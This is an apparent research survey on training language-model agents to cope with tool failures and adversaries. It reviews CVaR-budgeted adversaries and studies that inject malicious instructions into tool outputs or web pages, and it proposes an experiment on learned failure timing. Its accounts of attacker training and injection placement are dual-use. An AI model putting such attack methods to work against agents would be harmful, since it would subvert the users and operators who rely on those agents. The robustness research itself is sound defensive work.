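
This limit is what connects the budget to conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst share α of episodes. Imagine 100 equally likely episodes and a budget of 25. The adversary can raise the probability of each episode from 1% to at most 25%, so it has to spread the probability over at least four. It does the most damage by choosing the worst four, and the agent's expected return is then the average over the worst 4%. In general,

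max over π of min over ν of E[G] = max over π of CVaR_α[G], with α = 1/η.

Pinto and colleagues also wanted RARL to improve the worst cases, but a limit on the adversary's force doesn't correspond to a known value of α. Here, a researcher who cares about the worst 1% of episodes can set η to 100.

The adversary can use its budget during an episode instead of choosing whole episodes in advance. Suppose a robot earns 1 unless both its main sensor and its backup fail, in which case it earns 0, and each fails independently with probability 0.2. With a budget of 25, the adversary can multiply the main sensor's failure probability by 5, which makes that failure certain and leaves a budget of 5. It can then make the backup's failure certain in the same way, so the robot earns 0. With an initial budget of 5, it can make only one failure certain, so the robot earns 0.8 on average. The worst 20% of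 normal episodes have the same average, because they consist of the 4% in which both sensors fail and another 16% in which the robot succeeds.

The same arithmetic shows how pessimistic a budget that counts perturbations can be. In an episode of 40 steps that each fail with probability 0.05, four or more failures happen by chance about 14% of the time. But the chance that four particular steps all fail is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, so an ACReL adversary would need a budget of 160,000 to guarantee those four failures. Mannor and colleagues' method sets B by how many failures are likely. If the adversary then puts all of them at the most damaging steps, the result is much less likely than the same number of failures occurring anywhere in the episode.

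### How the ACReL adversary spends its budget

An ACReL adversary can regain some of its budget. Suppose it lowers the probability of a slip from 0.10 to 0.05, which raises the probability of no slip from 0.90 to 0.95. If the agent slips, the factor is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, so the budget doubles. If it doesn't slip, the budget shrinks by about 5%. These effects cancel out on average, so the adversary cannot count on building up its budget this way.

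The experiments used the lava grid, where the agent made a random move 10% of the time. Over 300,000 episodes, the adversary was most active at the start of each episode, when the agent was close to the lava. With larger budgets, it also learned to let the agent move more reliably than usual when it was far from both the lava and the goal. This sometimes restored part of the budget for the final approach, where the agent had to pass near the lava again. An adversary limited to a fixed number of perturbations can save them for later but can't regain any it has used.

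*ACReL* compares the learned paths with the best possible ones for budgets of 1, 25 and 100, with ten training runs for each. As the budget grew, the agents kept further from the lava, much as the best paths did. In four of the 30 runs, the agent learned to stand by a wall until time ran out. Two of these failures happened with a budget of 1, which leaves the adversary powerless, so it is more likely that the agents had trouble finding the goal than that alternating training was unstable, as it often is. A competing method without an adversary failed in 14 of 30 runs of the same length, and in seven when it trained for twice as long.

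The link between η and α is exact only at the equilibrium of the game. The proof that training reaches this equilibrium relies on convexity assumptions that neural networks do not generally satisfy. In the experiments, agents became more cautious when tested without an adversary, but they were not tested against newly trained adversaries.

### The cost of preparing for the worst

ROMANCE and WALL barely lowered the win rate in undisturbed battles, but win rate is a poor measure of how much caution hurts performance. A slow win or one with heavy losses still counts as a win, and the ordinary teams already won more than 90% of the time. The effect of caution is easier to see in the lava grid, where each step subtracts 0.035 from the reward and falling into the lava gives −1 instead of the +1 for reaching the goal. A detour of four extra steps subtracts 0.14, so it raises the average reward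 only if it reduces the chance of falling by more than about 7 percentage points. An agent trained for the worst 1% of episodes may take the detour for a much smaller reduction.

Whether a careful policy is better also depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a fast policy earns a reward of 10 normally and 2 under attack, while a careful policy earns 7 and 6. Worst-case training selects the careful policy, but the fast one earns more on average unless attacks occur in more than about 43% of episodes.

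An agent that keeps both policies can avoid some of this loss. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* trains a small set of policies in advance, then uses the rewards they earn during testing to decide which to rely on. The agent can therefore perform well when attacks are weak or absent and act more cautiously when they are strong.

This approach was designed for false observations with a per-step limit, and an episode budget would make it harder to use. An adversary with only a few perturbations can wait until a decisive step to attack, so the agent may not be able to detect the attack from its rewards until it has already caused harm. The agent could still learn over many episodes how common attacks are, if the adversary doesn't change its behavior in response.

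## What has training with tool failures done for language-model agents so far?

Training with tool failures has usually made language-model agents better at handling them, but too many failures can stop an agent from learning its task. In the main studies of 2025 and 2026, tool calls fail at random or according to a fixed rule. In the StarCraft battles, training against well-timed attacks produced more robust teams than training against randomly timed ones, but nobody appears to have compared well-timed and randomly timed tool failures.

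### The cost of random failures

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected tool failures at random to find out how much unreliable tools disturb training. Their agent plans trips in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency with six search tools. A plan succeeds only if it meets all the user's requirements, such as the budget, and breaks no commonsense rules. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, first learned to imitate successful examples and then trained with GRPO on about 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each.

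During GRPO training, every tool call had the same chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. The researchers varied this chance from 0% to 10%, then tested the agents with no failures. Success hardly changed at failure rates up to 5%, but at 10% it fell clearly, and training was slower and less steady. With the same reward and no failures in training, the 3B model succeeded on 48.2% of the 1,000 test tasks.

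No tools failed in this test, so it measures only how much training with faulty tools hurts performance when tools work. An agent trained with a 10% failure rate might still cope with failures better than one trained with none.

Even a low failure rate per call affects many episodes. The agent's initial training examples averaged about nine tool calls. With nine calls, a 5% failure rate causes at least one failure in 37% of episodes, and a 10% rate does so in 61%. Wu, Sun and colleagues think that at 10% the agent completed too few tasks to get a reliable reward signal. The error message may also have misled the agent into giving up on a working tool, because it described the tool as unavailable when a second call would have worked at least 90% of the time.

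### Mixing clean and noisy attempts

Random failures also distort GRPO's comparison of attempts within a group. An attempt with good decisions can earn less reward than a worse attempt if only the better one meets a failure, and the update then discourages the good decisions. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, reduce this problem with NoisyAgent. It makes 64 attempts at each task, adds noise to at most half of them, and compares noisy attempts only with each other.

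Suppose 24 of 32 clean attempts succeed, but only 8 of 32 noisy ones. Every success scores +0.5 against the overall average of 0.5. If each group has its own average, a clean success scores +0.25 and a noisy one +0.75, before division by the standard deviation. The agent therefore gets more credit for succeeding despite noise. Luck still affects scores within the noisy group, because one attempt may meet a harmless failure and another a fatal one.

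NoisyAgent trains agents with two kinds of noise. Tool noise replaces randomly chosen tool results with errors, or makes them incomplete, misleading or cluttered. User noise makes the simulated user vague, inconsistent or long-winded. Training starts without noise. Whenever the agent's success rates with and without noise come within five percentage points, the program makes more attempts noisy and alters tool results more often. The amount of noise therefore adapts to the agent, but the timing of tool failures remains random.

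Chen, Cai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on customer-service, delivery, in-store and travel tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over six equally weighted groups of tasks. NoisyAgent builds on GSPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Model and test | Before training | GSPO without noise | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, noisy | 14.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 |
| 8B, clean | 19.3 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
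| 32B, noisy | 21.5 | 27.5 | 32.1 |
| 32B, clean | 28.7 | 35.9 | 37.7 |

Noise in training added four to five points on noisy tasks and one to two points on clean ones. It probably did not hurt performance on clean tasks because training also included clean attempts. When the researchers made every attempt noisy, the 8B model's success on clean delivery tasks fell from 22.3% to 14.8%, barely above the 13.8% it had before training. On noisy delivery tasks it fell from 21.5% to 13.3%. Removing the clean attempts may also have disrupted the noise schedule, which depends on them. Keeping the noise at a fixed level throughout training lowered success by only about one point in each test.

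On noisy retail tasks, the 8B model trained with noise made 11.4 tool calls per episode, compared with 13.7 for the model trained without noise, and wrote about twice as much text.

Since both training and testing included user noise, these results don't show how much the agent gained from tool failures alone. The noisy benchmark also comes from largely the same group and covers the same two kinds of noise, so the test closely resembles the training.

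### Retry, switch or stop

If a random failure disappears on the next call, an agent that always retries looks robust. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting at the start of each episode what kind of recovery is possible. In some episodes the original tool remains usable, so retrying can work. In others, one tool is blocked throughout and the agent must switch to an alternative. In the rest, every route is blocked and the agent should stop and pass the problem on.

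Each call to an unblocked tool also fails at random with probability 0.4, until the episode has had five such failures, and the same tool can fail at most twice in a row. This is an episode budget of B = 5, but it is used at random. The budget runs out after roughly 13 calls on average, so calls late in a long episode rarely fail.

Six of the nine types of failure, such as timeouts and server errors, stop the tool from running. In the other three, the tool runs normally but returns partial, outdated or wrong data without warning.

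Chen, Nguyen and colleagues first tested seven models on ten sets of tasks without any training. Tool failures lowered success in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. They then studied two remedies. The first was reinforcement learning on 937 retail customer-service tasks with DAPO, another variant of GRPO. The second was Bayesian Tool Memory, a text in the agent's prompt that lists alternative tools, rules for recovery, and estimates of how often episodes recover from each type of failure. The agent had this memory during reinforcement learning, but the researchers could remove it for the test.

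The table gives success rates in per cent on 402 tasks not used in training. In the last column, the agent had five additional tools for reaching the same data in other ways.

| Model | Remedy | No failures | Failures, original tools | Failures, additional tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| 4B | Memory | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| 4B | Training | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| 4B | Both | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |
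| 8B | None | 58.3 | 33.3 | 39.4 |
| 8B | Memory | 57.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| 8B | Training | 56.8 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| 8B | Both | 59.4 | 41.4 | 44.6 |

With the original tools, training alone raised the 4B model's success under failures by 6.3 points, and the memory alone raised it by 16.8. Together they added 20.7 points, less than half of the drop the failures had caused. Neither remedy did much harm when the tools worked. Each trained model comes from a single training run, so part of the 6.3 points could be luck, although the 8B model's gain of 4.1 points suggests the effect is real.

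During the test, the program updated the memory's estimates after each episode according to whether the agent had succeeded, an advantage that a deployed agent might lack. But in a separate comparison on all 1,339 tasks, including those used for training, a memory with fixed estimates raised the 4B model's success rate from 23.2% to 37.8%, and updating the estimates raised it only a little further, to 41.6%. With standard GRPO and no memory, the success rate was 23.0%.

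The memory and the training helped with different failures. The memory raised success by 18 to 25 points in episodes with timeouts, rate limits, server errors or malformed responses. When a tool silently returned wrong facts, the memory lowered success from 33.8% to 29.2%, and adding training raised it to 39.8%. The memory's general advice about recovery is presumably of little use to an agent that hasn't noticed the failure.

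An agent that failed a task could still earn up to 0.3 for completing some of the required actions. Without this partial credit, every attempt at a given task earned the same reward for 38% of the training tasks, so the agent would have learned nothing from them. Training also needed a limit on how far the policy could move from its starting point, because otherwise the agent began to repeat itself and training collapsed within 25 to 30 updates. The reward never favoured stopping when a task was impossible, and the tests left out episodes with impossible tasks, so the study doesn't show that agents learned when to give up.

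Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also varied the failure rate and the budget. When only 5% of calls failed, the untrained 4B model succeeded on 53.2% of tasks, and the trained model with memory on 62.2%. The budget size mattered much less. At the original 40% failure rate, raising the budget from three failures to seven, while allowing longer runs of failures on one tool, lowered the untrained model's success only from 23.9% to 21.9%. Either the first few failures caused most of the drop in success, or many episodes ended before the budget ran out.

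### Learning from repaired recordings

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) taught agents to recover from tool failures by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They took recorded episodes from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks, and inserted failures such as timeouts and malformed outputs. They cut each recording at the failure and had GPT-5 write a continuation in which the agent recovers. They then trained models to reproduce the resulting examples, more than 50,000 in all, with extra weight on the recovery steps. When a tool fails during a task, a PALADIN agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the recovery action listed for it.

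GPT-5 acts as a teacher here, but it receives the recording already cut at the failure, so it chooses how to recover but not when the failure happens. Because the recording is already finished, the timing of the failure cannot depend on what the agent does during training.

The table gives task success in per cent on PaladinEval, the paper's own benchmark.

| Model | Original model | Trained on successful recordings | PALADIN without lookup | PALADIN |
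|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 23.6 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 37.5 | 60.4 | 66.3 | 79.5 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 52.9 | 56.8 | 70.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 17.5 | 47.3 | 42.7 | 78.7 |

PALADIN did much better than the original models and models trained only on successful recordings. But without the lookup, Gemma and Llama did no better with PALADIN than with training on successful recordings alone. Examples of recovery raised the other two models' results by 6 and 14 points. Much of PALADIN's benefit therefore comes from information supplied during the task, as with the memory in Bench2Robust.

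Several features of the evaluation make the results less certain. PaladinEval combines tasks with and without failures in one success rate, so the table can't show whether the training harmed performance on tasks without failures. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the agents, so the grades may favour its own style of recovery. Vuddanti and colleagues also report that the agents coped with unfamiliar types of failure, but nearly all the figures they give for this are identical to the main results. Gemma's success rate is 78.4% in their table and 87.4% in their text.

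### Better recovery without failures in training

An agent can get better at handling tool failures without encountering any in training. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *AgentRobustBench*, using a benchmark first called RobustBench-TC. It alters 199 short tasks in 22 ways, six of which are tool failures. The failure always hits the first tool call, and the score depends on what the model does next. They fixed the position so that timing wouldn't affect comparisons between types of error, so their results don't show which calls are the most harmful to lose. Across 21 models, tool failures lowered accuracy by about 30 points on average.

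They also used GRPO to train a 3B Qwen2.5 model on about 4,000 altered examples. These contained misspelled requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but no tool failures. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of the original model and a model trained on unaltered examples.

| Model | Unaltered tasks | Tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Trained on unaltered examples | 63.8 | 32.3 |
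| Trained on altered examples | 64.3 | 41.2 |

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the original model lost 23.7 points when tools failed. Training on unaltered examples increased that loss to 31.5 points, while training on altered examples kept it at 23.1 and improved overall accuracy. The reduction of about 27% that they emphasise compares the two trained models, so it mostly reflects avoiding the harm done by training on unaltered examples.

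Training with tool failures mainly made the agent give up less often. In 1,194 tests with a tool failure, the model trained on unaltered examples failed to make a second call 380 times, and the model trained on altered examples about 240 times. Wrong second calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 462. The benchmark gives full credit for repeating the correct call, so it rewards persistence. Persistence could hurt an agent in Bench2Robust's episodes with a blocked tool.

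Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Function Calling* that more persistence did little to help models cope with faulty tools. They tested 12 models, without training any, on ToolBench-X, their benchmark of 1,106 tasks with faulty tools. Every task can still be solved, for example by retrying, switching tools or checking one source against another, but the best model solved 51.3% of them. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models solved 35 to 50 percentage points more when the tools worked properly.

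Tian and colleagues then had the models retry tasks they had failed. Ten extra rounds of interaction raised overall success by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short explanation of the tools' faults raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. The models' main difficulty was recognizing the fault. PALADIN's stored failures and the memory in Bench2Robust supply similar information, which may explain why they helped so much. ToolBench-X builds its faults into the tools and doesn't vary their timing, so its results can't show whether a fault is harder to recognize at some steps than at others.

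### Has a learned adversary chosen the failing call?

Non-exhaustive searches found no study in which a learned adversary with an episode budget chooses which tool call fails while the agent trains, though one may exist. Some related work has part of this combination. *GenEnv* (2025) trains an agent alongside a learned simulator that adjusts task difficulty. In *Evo-Attacker*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to choose when to alter up to three tool results per run, but the agents it attacked were frozen.

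The closest match is *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), which trains both a web agent and an adversary. The adversary chooses when to insert a single misleading instruction into a simulated web page, so its budget is B = 1, but the tools don't fail. During training, the adversary picks the step using only the task and the first page, so its timing cannot respond to what the agent does.

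## How could an adversary time tool failures during language-model agent training?

An adversary could time tool failures by intercepting each of the agent's tool calls and deciding whether to let it through or make it fail. Researchers have tried most of the parts of such a system on robots, video games or web agents, but how the parts would work together during language-model training is an inference.

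### What the adversary would see and do

Before each tool call runs, the adversary would read the transcript so far, the call the agent is about to make, and the number of failures it can still cause. It would then answer "pass" or "fail". Fan and colleagues gave their car-crash adversary the same kinds of input, with sensor readings in place of text.

It is easy to build a program that sits between an agent and its tools and makes calls fail. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) wrapped the tools of a standard benchmark in a program that makes only one chosen call fail. A fixed rule chooses the call, and a learned adversary would replace that rule.

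To study timing, a researcher should keep the type of failure fixed and choose it carefully, because some types affect the final state much more than others. Kraishan ran six models on 24 tasks with at most one fault per run. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, which is within ordinary variation. Runs with a renamed parameter or a silently wrong result were also within that variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

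An adversary may therefore gain little from timing a single timeout well if the timeout clears on the next call. But these results are averages over faults placed by a fixed rule, and a timeout at the worst moment might do more harm. The adversary could also make one call fail several times in a row, until the agent gives up on it.

The adversary should also start out failing only a few calls, as the attackers in ROMANCE do, so that it sometimes has failures left in its budget to try on late calls.

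### What good timing could gain

Suppose a task takes 40 calls and three of them are decisive. Two failures at random positions hit at least one decisive call in 14.6% of episodes:

1 − (37/40 × 36/39) = 0.146

If every tool call fails with probability 0.05, an episode has two failures on average, and at least one decisive call fails in 14.3% of episodes. With the same average number of failures, an adversary that recognized the decisive calls would make one fail in every episode, so the agent would practise recovering from a decisive failure about seven times as often.

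Random injection could match well-timed failures only by causing many more of them. To hit a decisive call in half of all episodes, it would need to make about 21% of calls fail, or eight per episode. In the trip-planning experiments, a 10% failure rate already disturbed training.

The advantage of timing shrinks when decisive calls are common. If 15 of the 40 calls were decisive, two random failures would hit at least one of them in 62% of episodes, and perfect timing would do so only 1.6 times as often.

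A simple rule might also do nearly as well as a learned adversary. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in the data that tools return. They compared placing an instruction at the earliest point where the agent would read it with placing it at the second earliest point or a random one. Earlier instructions consistently did more harm, so attacking at the earliest point is a baseline that a learned adversary has to beat.

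Tool failures may not follow the same pattern. An agent that meets a timeout at call 2 has 38 calls left to recover, while a failed payment at call 39 may leave it no time. But *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that agents were less likely to finish a task when earlier failures stayed in the transcript, and an early failure stays there longest.

### The cost of finding the decisive calls

The direct way to measure how much a tool call matters is to make it fail and see what happens. *AgentCheck* (2026) does this by rerunning an agent with every tool response held constant except one. But a single rerun is weak evidence, because language-model agents vary so much between runs. Kraishan's fault-free runs disagreed with each other more than a third of the time, so a changed outcome may have nothing to do with the fault.

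Repeating the run gives a more precise estimate but takes many runs. The standard error of a success rate p measured over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% success, a standard error of 0.1 takes 25 runs, so measuring all 40 calls in one task takes 1,000 runs. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a small tool-using agent on a total of 19,200 attempts. That many runs would be enough to measure the calls in about 19 tasks.

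Even then, the measurements would be rough. A drop in success of 20 percentage points is only two standard errors from no effect, so with 40 calls to test, about one harmless call would appear to cause a drop that large by chance. The success rate without faults is also an estimate, which makes the comparison slightly less precise. If two failures do damage only in combination, the researcher has to test all 780 pairs of calls, which would take 19,500 runs.

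Restarting from a saved point just before the call would avoid about half of the computation, if the researcher can restore the tools' data as well as the transcript. But the result would describe only that run, and the agent may make different calls the next time it attempts the same task.

Reading the transcripts of failed runs takes fewer resources, but it doesn't settle which step was decisive either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the origin of the error in 88 runs and compared it with the step that human annotators labelled decisive. The two steps were the same in 45% of runs and within one step of each other in 59%.

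A learned adversary could pool its experience across tasks instead of measuring every call of every task. It could learn, for example, that payments tend to matter more than searches. This is the main practical argument for learning when to cause failures, and it depends on decisive calls sharing features that the adversary can recognize.

### Failures the agent can and cannot see

In the adaptive model that Mannor and colleagues solved, the agent knows when the adversary has acted. An explicit error message gives a language-model agent roughly the same information. To know how many failures were still to come, the agent would also need to know the starting budget and to tell the adversary's errors from ordinary ones, which are common. Kraishan's agents treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of checks on calls that had worked, and they reacted the same way to genuine errors from the tools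 themselves.

An agent may not make good use of an error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. After a failed call and its error message appeared in the transcript, the probability of repeating that call, measured among a fixed set of options, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Repeating a call makes sense after a timeout, but it doesn't help when the call itself was wrong.

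A silently wrong result is closer to a false observation. In Kraishan's experiments, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. Asking two of the models to check every result made no difference. An agent that receives silently wrong results faces a partially observable problem, so the efficient method for computing its best policy no longer applies.

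Whether the agent can recover from a silent error also depends on what it sees later. *SSCBench* (2026) distinguishes cases where later calls contradict the wrong value before it does damage, only afterward, or never. In the last case, even a careful agent may have no way to detect the error. Explicit errors are the better choice for a first experiment on timing, because most agents notice them and the theory is simpler.

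### Comparing attempts that failed at different calls

Well-timed failures would distort GRPO's comparison of attempts, as random failures do. If the adversary makes a search fail in one attempt and a payment fail in another, the group's average reward is a poor standard for judging either attempt.

Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time after a failed search and 20% of the time after a failed payment, and each failure occurs in half of the attempts. The variance of the reward is 0.25, and 0.09 of that, or 36%, comes from which call failed. Sakib measured the share of reward variance that comes from which faults an attempt meets, called the "luck share", in training with random tool faults. It was 33% to 38% at the start of training and 44% to 53% at the end.

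This kind of luck makes the updates noisier but doesn't necessarily bias them. Sakib proved that the updates are still correct on average if each attempt is scored against the average of the others, but the proof doesn't cover the usual GRPO step of dividing by the standard deviation. The proof is for random faults, but the same argument should hold for an adversary that reads the transcript, as long as its policy stays fixed during the group's attempts and it treats each attempt separately.

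One way to reduce the noise is to give every attempt in a group the same faults. Choosing faults by call number, such as "fail call 12", stops working once the attempts diverge, because call 12 may be a payment in one and a search in another. A rule such as "fail the first payment call" may work better. Sakib did something similar by tying each random draw to the tool, the record it acts on, and how many times the agent has already tried that combination. Two attempts then get the same draw when they first try to refund the same order, even if they do so at different points in the task.

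Sakib tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters in a simulated back office with 13 tools, where each eligible call had a 25% chance of a fault. Each task was attempted eight times, and each method had three training runs. On test tasks with faults, agents trained with shared faults succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those trained with separate faults and 56.4% for those trained without faults. Shared faults did better than separate faults in all three pairs of runs, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 percentage points.

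The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Sakib set the main criterion before most of the runs. Success averaged over all of training had to improve in every pair, and the average improvement across pairs had to be at least three points. The average improvement was 3.7 points, but one pair showed a tiny loss, so the method did not meet the criterion.

Shared faults also have drawbacks. Between 52% and 54% of groups with shared faults had the same reward for every attempt, compared with about 13% of groups with separate faults. If all eight attempts encounter the same severe fault, all eight may fail, and the agent then learns nothing from them under GRPO. The agent also encounters fewer combinations of faults, because each task has one instead of eight.

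A learned adversary could share its timing across a group of attempts and still react to the agent. It has to act partly at random to explore, but it could draw its random numbers once per group and tie them to events, as Sakib does. Every attempt in the group would then face the same adversary. The failures would still occur at different points, but only because the agent had acted differently.

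Another option is to replace GRPO with a method that uses a critic. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-using agent and an attacker with PPO, giving each its own critic to predict the final reward from the transcript so far. When an error message appears in the transcript, the critic can lower its prediction for that attempt alone, so the agent isn't penalized for the error. When both were trained against fixed attacks, the PPO agent completed 46.7% of tasks safely under adaptive attacks and the GRPO agent 36.9%. GRPO also took seven to eight times as long per training step. The attacks were malicious instructions, and nobody knows whether the gap would be as large with tool failures.

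### Faults that teach nothing

The agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, and the adversary likewise learns nothing from a task if all the faults it tries there do equal damage. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) showed that, under simplifying assumptions, GRPO's updates are largest when the outcomes in a group vary most, which means half succeed and half fail if those are the only two outcomes.

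An adversary rewarded only for failures has no reason to aim for an even split between successes and failures. The table shows three faults it might try on a shopping task, with eight attempts for each. The last column is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the success rate.

| Calls that fail | Successful attempts | Reward for failures | Reward for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
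| First payment call | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every payment call | 0 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

The first reward favours blocking every payment, which makes the task impossible if there is only one way to pay. A small budget prevents some of these attacks but not all, since one permanently missing tool may be enough to make a task impossible. The second reward favours the fault the agent can learn most from. Hashmi and colleagues use this formula in *AdvSim2Real* to choose training tasks, and applying it to an adversary's faults would be new.

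Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, describe the same weakness in an attacker that writes whole tasks for a tool-using agent. Its reward is the negative of the agent's average reward, so it can be high when every attempt fails equally badly. They keep that reward but multiply each task's contribution to both sides' updates by

w = 1 + λ(σ − σ̄)/max|σ − σ̄|

where σ is the standard deviation of the agent's rewards on the task, σ̄ is the average of σ over the tasks in the group, and the maximum is taken over the same tasks. A task that the agent always fails has σ = 0 and gets a low weight. With λ below 1 the weight stays positive, so the attacker still gains from impossible tasks, only less.

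The even-split reward also has a weakness, because it treats a fault as worthless if all eight attempts fail, which happens about 17% of the time when the agent's true chance of success is 20%. A reference program that knows the solution could check whether the task is still possible. Sakib's simulator includes one that retries and waits when necessary, and one of its tests used only faults from which an agent could recover within its call limit.

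*The Cost of Failure* suggests a way to learn from uniform groups. It adds a second score, the share of an attempt's tool calls that were valid and ran, which can rank attempts even when all of them fail. With an adversary, this score would have to exclude calls that the adversary caused to fail. Otherwise, an agent that made ten correct calls would score 0.8 if the adversary made two of them fail.

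### Should the adversary keep learning?

The Atari results give some reason to worry that timing learned on one agent may not suit another. It may not even suit the same agent later in training. Once the agent has learned to retry a failed payment, a failed payment call no longer decides the outcome, and an adversary that keeps attacking that call wastes its budget.

Wang and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep updating the attacker. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a frozen attacker and against one that kept learning. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on a safety benchmark, and the model's percentage success rates on simulated household tasks and on questions that need several tools.

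| Training | Successful attacks | Household tasks | Multi-tool questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 30.3 | 21.8 |
| Frozen attacker | 31.0 | 30.9 | 39.4 |
| Learning attacker | 22.9 | 36.7 | 40.1 |
| Learning attacker, weighted tasks | 17.8 | 43.7 | 48.0 |

Training against the learning attacker made the agent safer and better at ordinary tasks, and the weights improved it further. When only the attacker's updates used the weights, successful attacks fell to 14.1%, but success on household tasks also fell, to 29.1%. The attacker in these experiments changed the content of the tasks, so the gains are not direct evidence about timing.

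An agent that trains only against the newest adversary may forget how to handle older ones, as can happen with RARL. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore kept past versions of both the agent and the attacker as opponents. Training against fixed attacks cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3% to 31.0%. Training the agent and attacker together cut it to 28.1% without past opponents and 25.8% with them. A final stage, in which the agent imitated stronger models, cut it to 0.2%, so more of the total reduction came from imitation than from adversarial training.

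The same study supports letting the adversary read the transcript. With at most three injections per task, an attacker that saw the run so far and its own earlier attempts succeeded 38.8% of the time, compared with 29.6% when it saw neither. The places where it could act were fixed in advance, so it gained by changing what it wrote rather than when. It is unknown whether the transcript would help as much if the adversary were choosing between "pass" and "fail".

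One side can also become too strong for the other to learn. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains a chatbot and its attacker with GRPO, gives the attacker preliminary training so that the chatbot doesn't dominate. A tool-failure adversary might need less preparation because it doesn't have to write anything. The greater danger here seems to be an adversary that is too strong, and starting it with a small budget would be one way to limit its strength.

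*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the two sides' rewards should not be exact opposites. An adversary rewarded for an even split would fit this view, but it would no longer seek the worst case, so the guarantees for zero-sum games would not apply. Joint training can also work at very large scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained by self-play, that its developers used to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to malicious instructions.

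### The nearest experiment

AdvSim2Real, from October 2026, comes closest to the proposed design because its adversary chooses when to attack as well as which attack to use. A 4-billion-parameter web agent fills in forms on pages that a second model simulates, and a third model judges whether the agent succeeded. In the first stage of training, a task writer learns to propose tasks that the agent solves about half the time, and the agent trains on them. In the second stage, the adversary may insert one piece of malicious text into a page.

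The adversary earns reward for a "success flip", which is a run that succeeded without an attack but fails with one. The program first saves several runs without an attack. It then replays each one up to the chosen step, inserts the text and lets the agent continue. The reward is the share of originally successful runs that fail under attack, minus a penalty for repeating similar attacks. If five of six saved runs succeeded and two of those five fail under attack, the reward is 0.4 before the penalty. The sixth run doesn't count because the agent failed it without an attack.

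This reward would suit tool failures well, because it separates the harm a fault does from the difficulty of the task. But an attack that made the task impossible would earn the full reward, and Hashmi and colleagues did not check whether tasks could still be done after an attack.

The next table shows the percentage of 150 tasks that the judge accepted as complete. The learned adversaries are three versions saved during training. Kimi-K3, a much larger model that was not used in the training, also had one attack per run.

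| Agent | No attack | Learned adversaries | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.9 | 48.1 | 23.0 |
| First stage only | 79.3 | 54.3 | not tested |
| Second stage only | 76.7 | 57.0 | not tested |
| Both stages | 81.3 | 57.5 | 30.7 |

Training improved the agent's performance both with and without attacks, including against an adversary it had not trained against. The first stage, which contained no attacks, gave about two thirds of the improvement against the learned adversaries. The second stage alone gave nearly all of that improvement, but it also included ordinary tasks. Each agent in the table comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

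The experiment can't show whether timing mattered. Hashmi and colleagues say they did not isolate the effects of the three mechanisms in their design: the choice of half-solved tasks, the success-flip reward and the reuse of old attacks. They also did not report training with randomly timed attacks. During training, the adversary chooses a step in advance and gets no reward if the run ends before that step. During testing, it observes the run and decides at each step whether to act, which it was not trained to do.

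Kimi-K3 did far more damage than the learned adversaries, but probably not through better timing, since both acted on the second or third turn in the median run with an attack. Kimi-K3 attacked more often, in at least 95% of runs compared with 67% to 81%. Its requested text also appeared on the page in 72% to 81% of runs, while the exact text requested by the learned adversaries appeared in fewer than 0.5%.

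According to the training records, in one update from the first stage, before there was any adversary, 178 of 300 groups were uniform, meaning every attempt in the group got the same reward. An adversary that made hard tasks harder could easily increase that number.

### An experiment to isolate timing

A fair test would train the same agent on the same tasks in four ways:

1. No tool calls fail.
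2. Calls fail at random positions.
3. Calls fail by a simple rule, such as the first calls that change stored data.
4. A learned adversary chooses the calls after reading the transcript, the pending call and its remaining budget.

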